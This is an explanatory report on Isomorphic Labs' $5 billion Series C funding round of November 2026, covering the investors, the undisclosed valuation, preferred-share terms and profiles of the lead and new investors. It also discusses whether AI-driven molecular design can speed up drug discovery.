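# The investors in Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C of November 2026

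## The company, the round and the full list of investors

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design drugs. It grew out of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 17 November 2026 it announced that investors were putting in $5 billion. In May 2026 the trade publication BioSpace gave the record for a biotech funding round as $3 billion, which the drug-discovery company Altos Labs raised in 2022. Isomorphic has not yet tested a drug in people.

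### Where the company came from

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and many drugs work by lodging in a pocket on a protein's surface and changing what the protein does. A chemist who knows the shape can judge much better which molecules might fit. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed that an AI model could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, set up Isomorphic to turn that advance into medicines.

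Isomorphic Labs was incorporated on 24 February 2021, according to Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a company-data page. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)*, from the official British register, shows that the first officers were appointed that day. The company became public only in November, when Isomorphic Labs (2021) published a launch post by Hassabis that promised to rethink drug discovery "from first principles". Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, reported that Hassabis would lead the new business "in its initial phase". He is still chief executive, with Max Jaderberg as president, although he stopped running DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to 董 in *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*.

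Isomorphic and DeepMind are sister companies under Alphabet. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised DeepMind on creating Isomorphic, described it as a new company under Alphabet, which is also DeepMind's ultimate parent. An investor who buys shares in Isomorphic therefore gets no stake in DeepMind. Isomorphic is usually called a DeepMind spin-out, which is accurate about its science but a little misleading about its ownership. According to Pratty (2026), in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*, former Isomorphic president Colin Murdoch explained that the companies were separated because a drug company needs chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and DeepMind had no career ladder for them.

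The company's main asset is the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, a proprietary set of AI models. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released together in May 2024, could already predict how a small molecule sits against a protein. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly the molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making, and it looks for "cryptic" pockets, which are not visible in the protein by itself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), which summarised the company's February 2026 technical report, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly about half the time on the structures least like anything in the training data, against about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on familiar structures. These are the company's own figures for predictive accuracy, and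 a molecule that binds well can still fail as a medicine.

Isomorphic uses the engine in two ways. It designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune disease, and works for large pharmaceutical companies, which pay an upfront fee and more if the research reaches agreed milestones. It signed Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 and Johnson & Johnson in January 2026, and it announced a research collaboration with MSD two days after the November funding, according to TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*. The two 2024 deals were worth up to nearly $3 billion, but most of that depends on milestones. Lilly paid $45 million up front and Novartis paid $37.5 million. The total of $82.5 million is less than 2% of what investors put in this November, so for now shareholders are paying for most of the work.

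### What a funding round is

An unlisted company cannot easily sell shares to the general public, so it raises money in occasional rounds. In each round, it issues new shares and sells them to a small number of chosen investors, normally all at one price. These investors are called the syndicate. Rounds are conventionally named by letter, and a Series C is the third major sale of preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack.

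In a syndicate of a dozen or more investors, the lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the others accept those terms or stay out. Two firms can share this role as co-leads. The lead often invests the most, but it doesn't have to, and Isomorphic has not said whether either of its co-leads invested more than Alphabet did.

### The three rounds so far

Isomorphic has announced three rounds, and the table follows the company's own release for each.

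| Date | Amount | Lead | New investors | Returning investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital, GV | Alphabet |
| 12 May 2026 (Series B) | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Thrive Capital, Alphabet, GV |
| 17 November 2026 (Series C) | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, several unnamed | Alphabet, Thrive Capital, MGX, GV, CapitalG, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
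| Total | $7.7 billion | | | |

Secondary accounts disagree about the first row. Pratty dated the 2025 round to May and said Thrive and GV led it together. But Isomorphic Labs (2025) dated its announcement 31 March and named Thrive alone as lead, with GV taking part and Alphabet, an "existing investor", adding more. The company is the better authority on both points. It called the round its "first external funding round" and did not use the name Series A, which is only inferred from the Series B that followed.

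In its May 2026 release, Isomorphic Labs (2026) listed CapitalG as a new investor and GV as an existing one. CapitalG is also easy to mistake for an earlier backer, because Alphabet funds both firms. News coverage at the time did little to clarify this. Pratty left CapitalG out of the list of investors, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) named Alphabet but neither firm.

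The $7.7 billion total for the three rounds includes money from Alphabet, which took part in all of them, so outside investors contributed less than that. The total excludes whatever Alphabet spent on Isomorphic in the company's first four years, before March 2025.

The second round was three and a half times the size of the first. The third, six months later, was more than double the second and makes up nearly two-thirds of the total. Thrive led the first two rounds. Two new investors led the third, in November, and Thrive took part on the terms they had negotiated.

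### Who is in the Series C

Isomorphic Labs (2026) named ten investors in its press release of 17 November. Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, two American investment firms, co-led the round. Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley venture firm also known as a16z, also invested, as did "several other new investors" whom the company did not identify. The release also lists "continued significant investment" from Alphabet and the participation of "all existing investors": Thrive Capital and GV, which first invested in 2025, and MGX, CapitalG, Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which joined in May 2026.

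The wording separates Alphabet from the "existing investors", although it has backed the company longest, and groups GV and CapitalG with the outsiders, although they invest Alphabet's money. Three of the ten investors, Alphabet, GV and CapitalG, belong to the Alphabet group. Another three are state-backed: MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. The other four, Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive, are private firms.

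Many accounts of the round leave out the three state-backed funds. MoveTheNeedle.news, for example, named only Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Alphabet. Anyone who read only that list would think the Series C investors were all private and American, when funds backed by three governments also took part. Some press reports give the complete list, including *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026).

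The order of the names is not a reliable guide to how much each investor paid. The company indicated the size of only one investment, Alphabet's, which it called "significant". That could mean a few hundred million dollars or a couple of billion. The company also called the round "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it was raising. It did not say how much more, and companies have good reason to mention oversubscription when it happens.

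### How the round became public

The news came out in stages over forty days. On 8 October Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Isomorphic was in early talks to raise money. Gonzalez (2026), in *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*, relayed the report the same day. Deutscher noted that it gave neither the size of the deal nor the names of any investors. The company did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 董.

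In Bloomberg's second report, on 4 November, its sources now put the target at about $5 billion and the valuation at about $50 billion, but warned that the financing had not closed and that details could change. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, added that The Next Web had not independently verified the story. The company announced the round thirteen days later.

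The announcement showed that Bloomberg's sources were right about the round and its size, which is some reason to take their $50 billion valuation seriously too. But the company has never confirmed that figure, and the valuation could have changed late in the negotiations even if the amount raised did not. Bloomberg had also reported on the Series B before Isomorphic announced it in May.

### What the money is for

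In its November release, the company listed what it would use the money for but did not say how much would go to each purpose. It plans to keep developing IsoDDE and to build more advanced models of biology. It also wants a network of partners to study the mechanisms of disease, since researchers have to work out whether a protein is worth targeting before they can design a drug against it. It plans "global infrastructure" for what it calls AI-led bioengineering, which could mean laboratories, computing or both. It will also build up the organisation it needs to take its drug candidates into clinical trials.

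Hassabis gave more detail in an interview with Bloomberg, which Dina quoted in the report on the closed round. The company would use the money to move beyond small molecules, the chemically simple compounds in most pills, into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies. Hassabis said the aim was "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". That ambition partly explains the size of the round. A biotech company with one or two promising compounds would struggle to spend $5 billion on them before it knew whether they worked, but a company that plans to run many programmes at once, and to pay for the computing and trials itself, could spend that much.

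Much of the list repeats earlier plans. In March 2025 Isomorphic said that it would spend its $600 million on AI research, new staff and bringing its own programmes into clinical development. In May 2026 it again named the drug design engine, hiring and progress towards the clinic. The November list mainly adds the partner network for disease biology and the plan to build its own clinical-development infrastructure. That plan suggests that the company means to take at least some of its drugs through trials itself, rather than hand them all to a larger firm at the laboratory stage.

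### What Isomorphic did not disclose

The largest gap is the valuation, which the company declined to give, according to Bloomberg and Reuters. Without it, nobody can say what percentage of Isomorphic the $5 billion bought. Hassabis also would not give the valuation or the size of Alphabet's holding at the time of the Series B, according to 董.

The announcement also gave no amount for any single investor. The $5 billion is split among ten named investors and an unknown number of others, and any of them could have contributed much more than the rest. The word "several", used for the unnamed investors, suggests more than two. They might be minor participants that wanted no publicity or larger ones that asked for privacy, and the announcement doesn't indicate which.

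Lead investors often ask for a board seat, but the company did not say whether Greenoaks or Sequoia got one. It also did not describe the rights that come with the new shares. Preferred shares commonly carry a liquidation preference, a right to get a set sum back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. The strength of that right affects how much risk the buyers are taking. Investors may also have a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough of each later round to keep their percentage ownership. All the existing investors took part in the November round, as one would expect if they had such rights and used them in full, but they could just as well have bought less or more than their share.

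## What share of the company $5 billion could buy

The share of Isomorphic that $5 billion bought depends on the company's valuation, which it has kept private. If the investors had valued the whole company at $10 billion, they would have bought half of it. If they valued it at about $50 billion, as Bloomberg's unnamed sources said, they bought about a tenth.

### From a valuation to a percentage

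A company that is raising money has two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. A company worth $45 billion that takes in $5 billion in cash is worth $50 billion afterwards. The investors' share follows from the post-money figure:

share sold = new money / post-money valuation

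At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, $5 billion of new money buys 10% of the company. If the $50 billion was a pre-money figure, the post-money valuation is $55 billion and the same money buys 9.1%. The table applies the formula to the range Bloomberg's sources gave.

| Reported valuation | Share sold if the figure is post-money | Share sold if the figure is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 12.5% | 11.1% |
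| $45 billion | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| $50 billion | 10.0% | 9.1% |

Neither Dina nor Deutscher, relaying Bloomberg's figures, said whether the sources meant a pre-money or post-money valuation. Dina wrote in November that the round "would put" the valuation at about $50 billion. That sounds more like a post-money figure, because a round produces a post-money valuation, but journalists use such phrases loosely. The word "about" adds roughly as much uncertainty as the type of valuation does. A post-money valuation of $47 billion or $53 billion could be reported as "about $50 billion", and the share sold would then be 10.6% or 9.4%.

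The valuation figures also all come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who gave a range of $40 billion to $50 billion. On the same day in October, Gonzalez used $40 billion in a headline and Deutscher used $50 billion. People close to a deal sometimes benefit when a high number circulates before it closes. After the round closed, Dina had no newer figure and repeated the $50 billion. The examples below treat $50 billion as the post-money valuation because it is the most recently reported figure and makes the arithmetic easy.

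### What one investor's cheque would buy

At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, each $500 million buys 1% of Isomorphic. An investor that put in $100 million would own 0.2%, and one that put in $2 billion would own 4%. At a $40 billion valuation, each $500 million would buy 1.25%.

Nobody outside the deal can yet calculate a particular firm's stake, because Isomorphic Labs gave no individual amounts, and neither Dina nor MoveTheNeedle.news reported any for Sequoia, Greenoaks or Andreessen Horowitz. Investors rarely split a round evenly, and this one included unnamed investors, so dividing the $5 billion equally among the ten named ones, which would give each 1%, is not a reliable estimate.

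Even at the lowest valuation in the reported range, all the investors in the round together would have bought at most 12.5% of Isomorphic. Alphabet and the six other returning investors took part of that, so Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and the unnamed newcomers must together have bought less than 12.5%, and probably less than 10%. One of them could own more only by also buying shares from an existing holder, and there is no report of that.

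Returning investors' stakes are harder to estimate because they already owned shares. Those older holdings shrank as a percentage of the company when it issued new shares, an effect called dilution. If the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged company, the older shares make up 90%, and an investor that had 5% and bought nothing in November would now have 4.5%.

### How much the price has risen since May

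The company's May 2026 valuation is also missing, so it is unclear how steep a rise the reported $50 billion represents. Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) described the May round as "completed at an undisclosed valuation". Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025) also reported no valuation for the March 2025 round.

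Without the price, any estimate has to rest on assumptions. The formula can also be used to calculate the company's value from an assumed stake. If the $2.1 billion raised in May bought 10% of Isomorphic, the company was worth $21 billion after that round, and if it bought 25%, the company was worth $8.4 billion. Isomorphic has not disclosed the actual percentage.

Comparing the new pre-money valuation with the old post-money valuation shows how the value of a share changed. The comparison uses the new pre-money figure because the post-money one includes the investors' $5 billion in cash, which is not a gain for existing shareholders. The table shows the results for three possible percentages of the company sold in May, assuming Isomorphic issued no other shares between the two rounds.

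| Assumed share of the company that $2.1 billion bought in May 2026 | Post-money valuation in May on that assumption | Rise in share price if the Series C was at $50 billion post-money | Rise if it was at $40 billion post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8.4 billion | 5.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 15% | $14 billion | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | $21 billion | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |

If the Series C valued Isomorphic at $50 billion, a $100 million investment made in May would be worth about $540 million on paper if the May round sold 25% of the company, but only about $210 million if it sold 10%. Dividing $50 billion by the May valuation would overstate the gain because the $50 billion includes the new cash. In the 25% case, it would give nearly six times instead of 5.4. If the $2.1 billion raised in May had bought only about 4.7% of the company, Isomorphic would already have been worth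 $45 billion then, and the share price would not have risen.

Older share prices are on the public record, but they are weak evidence of the company's value. According to a 2024 report by the news site Sifted, republished by BeBeez, official filings show that Isomorphic issued £89 million of shares in 2021 at £1 each and £182 million in 2024 at £1.65 each. If those were the only shares, the 2024 price would have valued the company at about £330 million. But Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic at the time and would still own all of it after buying more shares at any price, so nobody had a reason to negotiate. Any jump in the price in March 2025 would partly reflect the arrival of a buyer that did have a reason to negotiate.

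### Why a headline valuation is not a market price

A listed company's value comes from a share price that thousands of buyers and sellers revise all day. A private company has no such price, so its value is usually calculated from its latest funding round. As *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) explains, the price per share in that round is multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that the company would have to issue if everyone with a right to shares used it. A few investors agreed to that price for a small part of the company, and the headline valuation applies it to every share, although nobody has offered to buy the whole company for the total.

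Applying the latest share price to the whole company works only if all shares are worth the same, and in a venture-backed company they usually aren't. The latest investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra protections, while founders and staff generally hold ordinary (common) shares. Valuing ordinary shares at the preferred price therefore overstates the company's total value.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020, is the standard attempt to measure the overstatement. Gornall and Strebulaev took 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, read the terms of each class of share in legal filings, and used a model to price each class separately. The reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the resulting fair value, and for 14 companies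 they were more than double it. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. According to Stanford GSB (2017), an earlier version of the study found that all 116 companies it covered were overvalued and that a similar share, 53, were worth less than $1 billion.

Some terms inflate a valuation much more than others. About 15% of the companies had promised recent investors a minimum return if the company went public, which generally means giving them extra shares if the offering price is too low. Another 24% had let them veto a public offering at a low price, and 30% had given them the right to be repaid before all other investors. An investor with such protection can afford to pay more per share, and the company can then announce the higher valuation without mentioning the promise.

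If Isomorphic's headline figure were inflated by the sample's average, $50 billion would correspond to a fair value of about $34 billion. This is only an illustration, because Gornall and Strebulaev studied American companies and the size of the correction depends on terms that Isomorphic has not published. The correction could be smaller for Isomorphic, since a company with more offers than it needs, as Isomorphic says it had, does not have to make generous promises to get a good price. It could also be larger, because even a plain protection against loss is worth more when the outcome is very uncertain, as it is for a drug company with nothing yet in human trials.

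Gornall and Strebulaev's correction takes the price of the newest shares as given and works out what the other shares must be worth. It doesn't account for the possibility that the investors misjudged the company and paid $5 billion for shares that will turn out to be worth much less.

Their point has not changed ordinary practice much. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, published seven years after the first version of their study, acknowledges that the usual calculation ignores the differences between types of share. The press figures for Isomorphic, from $40 billion to $50 billion, also appear to be headline valuations calculated this way.

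### Who gets paid first

The most common protection is the liquidation preference, the right to be repaid ahead of ordinary shareholders. Under a standard one-times preference, investors get back what they paid. They can instead give up the preference and convert their shares into ordinary ones, which they will do whenever their percentage of the sale price is worth more.

The table shows how the Series C investors would fare at different sale prices if they paid $5 billion for 10% of Isomorphic and have a standard one-times preference. It leaves out any preferences from earlier rounds.

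| Sale price | 10% of the price | What the investors receive | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

If the company were sold for $20 billion, 60% below its post-money valuation, these investors would still get back their full $5 billion. The other holders would receive $15 billion for 90% of the shares, instead of the $18 billion they would get if the proceeds were split equally among all shares. The preference makes the investors' shares worth more than ordinary ones in any sale below $50 billion. At $50 billion it stops mattering, because 10% of the company is then worth what they paid.

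Some preferences are stronger, so two rounds at the same headline valuation can be quite different deals. With a two-times preference, the investors would take $10 billion from the $20 billion sale. With a "participating" preference, they would take their $5 billion plus 10% of the remaining $15 billion, or $6.5 billion in total.

What Series C investors would receive in a sale also depends on how their shares rank against those from earlier rounds. Investors have put in $7.7 billion since March 2025. Suppose that all of it bought preferred shares with a one-times preference, and that a buyer then took the company for $6 billion. If the Series C is repaid first, its investors get their full $5 billion, and investors in the earlier rounds share the remaining $1 billion, or 37 cents for each dollar they put in. If all the rounds rank equally, every investor gets 78 cents on the dollar. Naked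 Capitalism's *After We Amplified Warnings of Wildly Overvalued Unicorns, They Crash and Burn* (2025) described early shares as "frequently junior" to more recent ones. Gornall and Strebulaev's count suggests that ranking the newest investors ahead of all others is a minority practice, though not a rare one.

A sale at such a price is possible even for a company that investors have just valued at tens of billions. Exscientia, another British company that designed drugs with AI, raised more than $600 million before it went public in 2021, and the American company Recursion agreed to buy it in 2024 for $688 million, according to BeBeez. Exscientia's early backers probably could not have relied on their preferences in that sale, because private investors' preferences normally lapse when a company lists. For this reason, some investors also ask for a separate guarantee that applies to a public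 offering.

### The right to keep buying

A pro rata right lets an investor keep its percentage of a company when the company raises a new round, but it doesn't protect the value of the investment. Using the right in full costs the investor's percentage multiplied by the size of the round. An investor with 5% of Isomorphic before November would have needed to buy 5% of the Series C, which is $250 million. The same investor would have needed $105 million to keep its 5% in the May round. The right gets more expensive to use as rounds get bigger, so small funds often let it lapse.

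The right is valuable because it is optional. Its holder can wait to see how the company does before deciding whether to invest more at the price the new lead investors negotiated. In an oversubscribed round, it may also be the only way for an earlier backer to get as many shares as it wants.

Existing holders cannot all have kept their percentages in November, whatever rights they had. Together they owned 100% of the company before the round, so they would have had to buy the entire $5 billion to keep their percentages. Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and other new investors bought part of the round, and each percentage point they acquired reduced the existing holders' combined share by the same amount. If the new investors supplied $3 billion, for instance, that share fell from 100% to 94%. Isomorphic has not said whose percentage fell. It could have been staff with ordinary shares,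 who seldom have pro rata rights, or Alphabet, or one of the funds that joined earlier.

### Where the terms might come to light

Isomorphic has not published any of these terms for the Series C, but British company law may make some of them public. A British company that issues shares must report it to Companies House within a month, on a form called *Return of allotment of shares* (2026). The form requires the number of shares in each class and the amount paid for each share, including anything above its face value. The company must also set out the rights attached to each class, including any right to capital if the company is wound up. A liquidation preference would appear there.

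Anyone could work out the post-money valuation from such a return by multiplying the price of a new share by the total number of shares in issue. The result would be slightly too low because it would leave out shares promised to staff. The return gives details by class of share, not by buyer, so it would not show what Sequoia or any other firm paid.

This depends on which company the investors bought into. Endole lists a share issue by Isomorphic Labs Limited on 31 March 2025, the day Isomorphic announced its first outside funding, and another on 31 August. The dates fit equally well with outsiders buying shares directly in the British company or buying into a holding company above it, which then used the money to buy new shares in the British company. Endole's page, from about December 2025, shows a single shareholder, which would favour a holding company, but the latest ownership statement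 it lists dates from February 2025, before any outsider had invested. If there is a holding company registered outside Britain, the British filings would show only the price of shares issued within the group, which could be as arbitrary as the £1.65 of 2024.

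## The new investors: Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz

Isomorphic Labs named Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz as new investors in the Series C. None of them was among the investors the company listed in May, so unless they bought shares privately between then and the Series C, they paid the November price for all their shares.

All three are venture capital firms. They raise money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, pool it in funds, and buy shares in private companies that they hope to sell years later for much more. A traditional fund lasts about ten years. All three also do growth investing, buying shares in private companies that have outgrown small early rounds and may need hundreds of millions of dollars at a time.

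| Firm | Latest large fund | Partner | Reason given in Isomorphic's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenoaks | $2.5 billion, July 2025 | Neil Mehta, founder | Drug discovery is a huge optimisation problem, and Isomorphic's models can predict a way through it |
| Sequoia Capital | About $7 billion, for late-stage companies | Konstantine Buhler | Isomorphic is building "foundational technology" and has a growing set of drug candidates |
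| Andreessen Horowitz | $8.5 billion, for growth companies, August 2026 | None named; David George runs growth investing | None |

### Greenoaks

Greenoaks is the smallest of the three and the least known outside the industry. Neil Mehta and Benny Peretz founded it in San Francisco in 2012, according to InforCapital's database entry *Greenoaks fund of one*. In 2025 it had nine investment professionals managing nearly $15 billion in 55 core companies, according to a profile of Mehta in the investing magazine Colossus. That is an average of about four new companies a year.

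Mehta prefers a few large positions to many small ones. In 2012 Greenoaks put 40% of its first fund into Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, and soon owned more than 15% of it. If Greenoaks had lost that money, the rest of the fund would have had to grow by two-thirds to break even. Coupang eventually returned about $8 billion, which accounts for a large part of the firm's profits. Colossus put Greenoaks' gross profits on all its investments at more than $13 billion.

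Greenoaks can hold investments for a long time. Blarkad's *GREENOAKS CAPITAL PARTNERS LLC* (2026), which summarises a regulatory filing, lists only ten stock-market holdings at the end of March 2026, worth $2.3 billion together. Coupang was still one of them, fourteen years after the first investment. But in the first quarter of 2026 Greenoaks sold its last shares in Toast, a restaurant-software company, and probably most of its shares in Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, since the value of that holding fell by 72%.

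Greenoaks came to Isomorphic with plenty of experience investing in technology companies but little visible experience with medicines. Of the holdings these sources name, Veeva is the closest to a drug investment, and most of the others are in retail, finance, travel and software. InforCapital also lists the AI companies Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Scale AI, which prepares training data.

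Greenoaks' usual cheque size is less clear. F4 Fund, an unofficial database, puts it at $25 million to $75 million, but even the top of that range would be only 1.5% of the Series C, which seems too little for a co-lead. A better comparison may be Greenoaks' investment in Safe Superintelligence, the AI laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Colossus cited press reports that Greenoaks led the laboratory's funding round in early 2025 and invested more than $500 million. Neither company has confirmed this, and Mehta declined to discuss it.

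Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Greenoaks had raised $2.5 billion for its sixth fund. A $500 million cheque would use a fifth of that. Greenoaks can write larger cheques than the fund alone would allow, though, because some of its backers give it extra money to invest alongside the fund. InforCapital describes one such arrangement, in which New Mexico's state investment council committed up to $75 million to a separate account, on top of $75 million for the fund itself.

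Safe Superintelligence also resembled Isomorphic in having a famous scientist in charge and no product. It did not plan to release one until it had built an AI far more capable than any human. The resemblance may be a better guide to Greenoaks' thinking than Mehta's press statement. Mehta told Colossus that the firm's job is to understand what founders are trying to do, and he compared founders to painters. An investor with that outlook could find Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a sufficient reason to invest, and Mehta's statement does name "Demis, Max, and the Isomorphic team". However, Hassabis is an unusual founder for Greenoaks because he started the company inside Alphabet and has never had to build it without a corporate parent.

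### Drug discovery as an optimisation problem

In Isomorphic Labs' release, Mehta gave his investment thesis, meaning his reasons for expecting the company to become worth much more. He called discovering and developing medicines "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" and said Isomorphic is building systems that predict complex biological behaviour and "systematically map the path to new medicines".

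To optimise something, you need a set of options, a way to score them, and a method of searching for the best score. For a small-molecule drug, the options are all the molecules a chemist could in principle make, commonly estimated at 10^60. The score combines many properties. The molecule should bind tightly to its target protein but not to other proteins, dissolve in the body, resist breakdown by the liver for long enough to work, and do little harm. A laboratory might make and test a few thousand compounds for one project. If a model can predict the score from a molecule's structure, chemists can search millions of molecules on a computer and make only the most promising.

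Mehta argues that this search is the main obstacle to drug discovery, so the company with the best predictions will find better drugs sooner. There are reasons to doubt that the search is the main obstacle.

One is that researchers often do not know what to optimise for. A molecule can do exactly what its designers wanted and still fail because they chose the wrong target. Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat, for example, blocked an enzyme that helps to produce amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. It lowered amyloid, but patients did not get better. A more accurate model of how the drug bound to the enzyme would not have helped, because the researchers' mistake was about the disease.

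Prediction also depends on data. AlphaFold could learn from a large public collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. No comparable collection shows how hundreds of thousands of molecules behave in human patients. "You need data for any AI model," Hassabis told Fortune (2025), which described the partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly as one source of data. He also thought researchers could get much more out of the data they already had.

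Clinical trials also take years, however quickly a drug is designed. If a medicine takes twelve years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials and regulatory review, cutting the laboratory work to one year would save three years, a quarter of the total. That would be valuable, but it would not transform the industry.

Failure rates are a better argument for Mehta's thesis than speed. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 10 are approved, and half of the 90 failures had the wrong target. Better molecular design couldn't have saved those 45. The other 45 might have failed because the molecule was toxic or because too little of it reached the right tissue, and a better molecule might have avoided that. If perfect design saved them all, 55 drugs would succeed instead of 10. Saving even 10 would double the number of approvals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Isomorphic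 could be very valuable even if prediction is only one of several bottlenecks.

The company also seems to believe that better molecular predictions are not enough. It plans to spend part of the $5 billion on research partners who study how diseases work, and part on preparing for clinical trials.

### Sequoia Capital

Sequoia has been investing in Silicon Valley since 1972. It backed Google, which later became Alphabet, in 1999 and has made a great deal of money from that investment. It invests at every stage, from a founder's first funding to very large late rounds, and has no typical cheque size.

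Isomorphic has not said which Sequoia fund bought the shares, but the investment would fit Sequoia's late-stage arm, which covers the United States and Europe. That arm has a new fund of about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia raises $7 billion for its biggest-ever late-stage fund*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. The comparable fund in 2022 was $3.4 billion. The new fund was Sequoia's first big fundraising since Alfred Lin and Pat Grady took over the firm's leadership in November 2025.

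Sequoia can also hold investments longer than most venture firms. In 2021 it set up a permanent fund that can keep shares in companies after they go public, without having to sell them when a ten-year fund ends. That could matter for Isomorphic, since a drug that enters trials in 2027 might not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

Konstantine Buhler, the Sequoia partner named in Isomorphic's release, wrote that the company was building "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and turning advanced AI into "a growing portfolio of drug candidates". The foundational technology is the drug design engine, which could be useful for many diseases but is worth little unless it produces good drugs. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had more than 20 programmes under way, according to Dina. A programme is a project aimed at a particular target or disease, and some may be far from producing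 a molecule that could be given to a person.

Sequoia had been interested in the company for some time. On 29 April 2025, four weeks after Isomorphic announced its first outside funding, the firm released a podcast interview with Max Jaderberg, then Isomorphic's chief AI officer and now its president. The Sequoia partner Stephanie Zhan hosted it (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). In Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI* (2025), Jaderberg said the company "isn't about developing therapeutics for a particular indication or particular target" (an indication is the condition a drug treats). The company aimed to build a general system that it could use again and again.

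Jaderberg also expected a "Move 37 moment" in drug design, according to Sequoia Capital. DeepMind's AlphaGo program played Move 37 in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Jaderberg hopes that models will likewise propose molecules that no chemist would have thought of, with AI agents searching the whole range of possible designs. The comparison is imperfect because a game of Go has fixed rules and a clear winner within hours, while it might take a decade to find out whether a strange new molecule works.

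Buhler's statement about foundational technology is close to what Jaderberg said on the podcast. Yet Sequoia was not among the named investors in May 2026, more than a year after the interview. It may have wanted more evidence first, such as the February 2026 report on the drug design engine, or it may have wanted to invest but found no room or disliked the terms. If it chose to wait for more evidence, it probably paid a higher price for its shares.

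### Andreessen Horowitz

Isomorphic's release includes statements from Mehta and Buhler but none from Andreessen Horowitz. Isomorphic also did not specify which of the firm's funds invested. Money from its specialist biotechnology team, Bio + Health, would suggest that scientists and doctors had examined the drug programmes, while money from its separate growth team would look more like a bet on AI.

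Andreessen Horowitz's investment more likely came from its growth fund than its Bio + Health fund, mainly because the growth fund is much larger. When the firm raised more than $15 billion in January 2026, it set aside $700 million for Bio + Health and $6.75 billion for growth. By the end of August it had increased the growth fund to $8.5 billion, according to *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026). A $300 million investment would take more than 40% of the Bio + Health fund but less than 4% of the growth fund. The two teams could also have split the investment, or the Bio + Health team could have assessed the science while the growth fund paid.

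George and Raghuram published their post eleven weeks before the Series C and did not mention Isomorphic, so the post is only indirect evidence of why the firm invested. The six large trends they wanted to back were the use of AI by businesses, AI for consumers, robotics, the rebuilding of computing infrastructure, American defence and industry, and healthcare. They put healthcare at 18% of GDP and expected it to change "as our biology becomes programmable".

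The word "programmable" implies that scientists will be able to change how a body works as deliberately as engineers change software. This is a bolder claim than Mehta's. A programmer can read the code and rerun it in seconds, but nobody has a full description of a human cell, and testing a change in people takes years. Some treatments already come fairly close, such as mRNA vaccines, which contain instructions that a patient's cells follow. Isomorphic has mostly worked on small molecules, which don't carry instructions, but its plan to move into other kinds of drugs would bring it closer to this idea.

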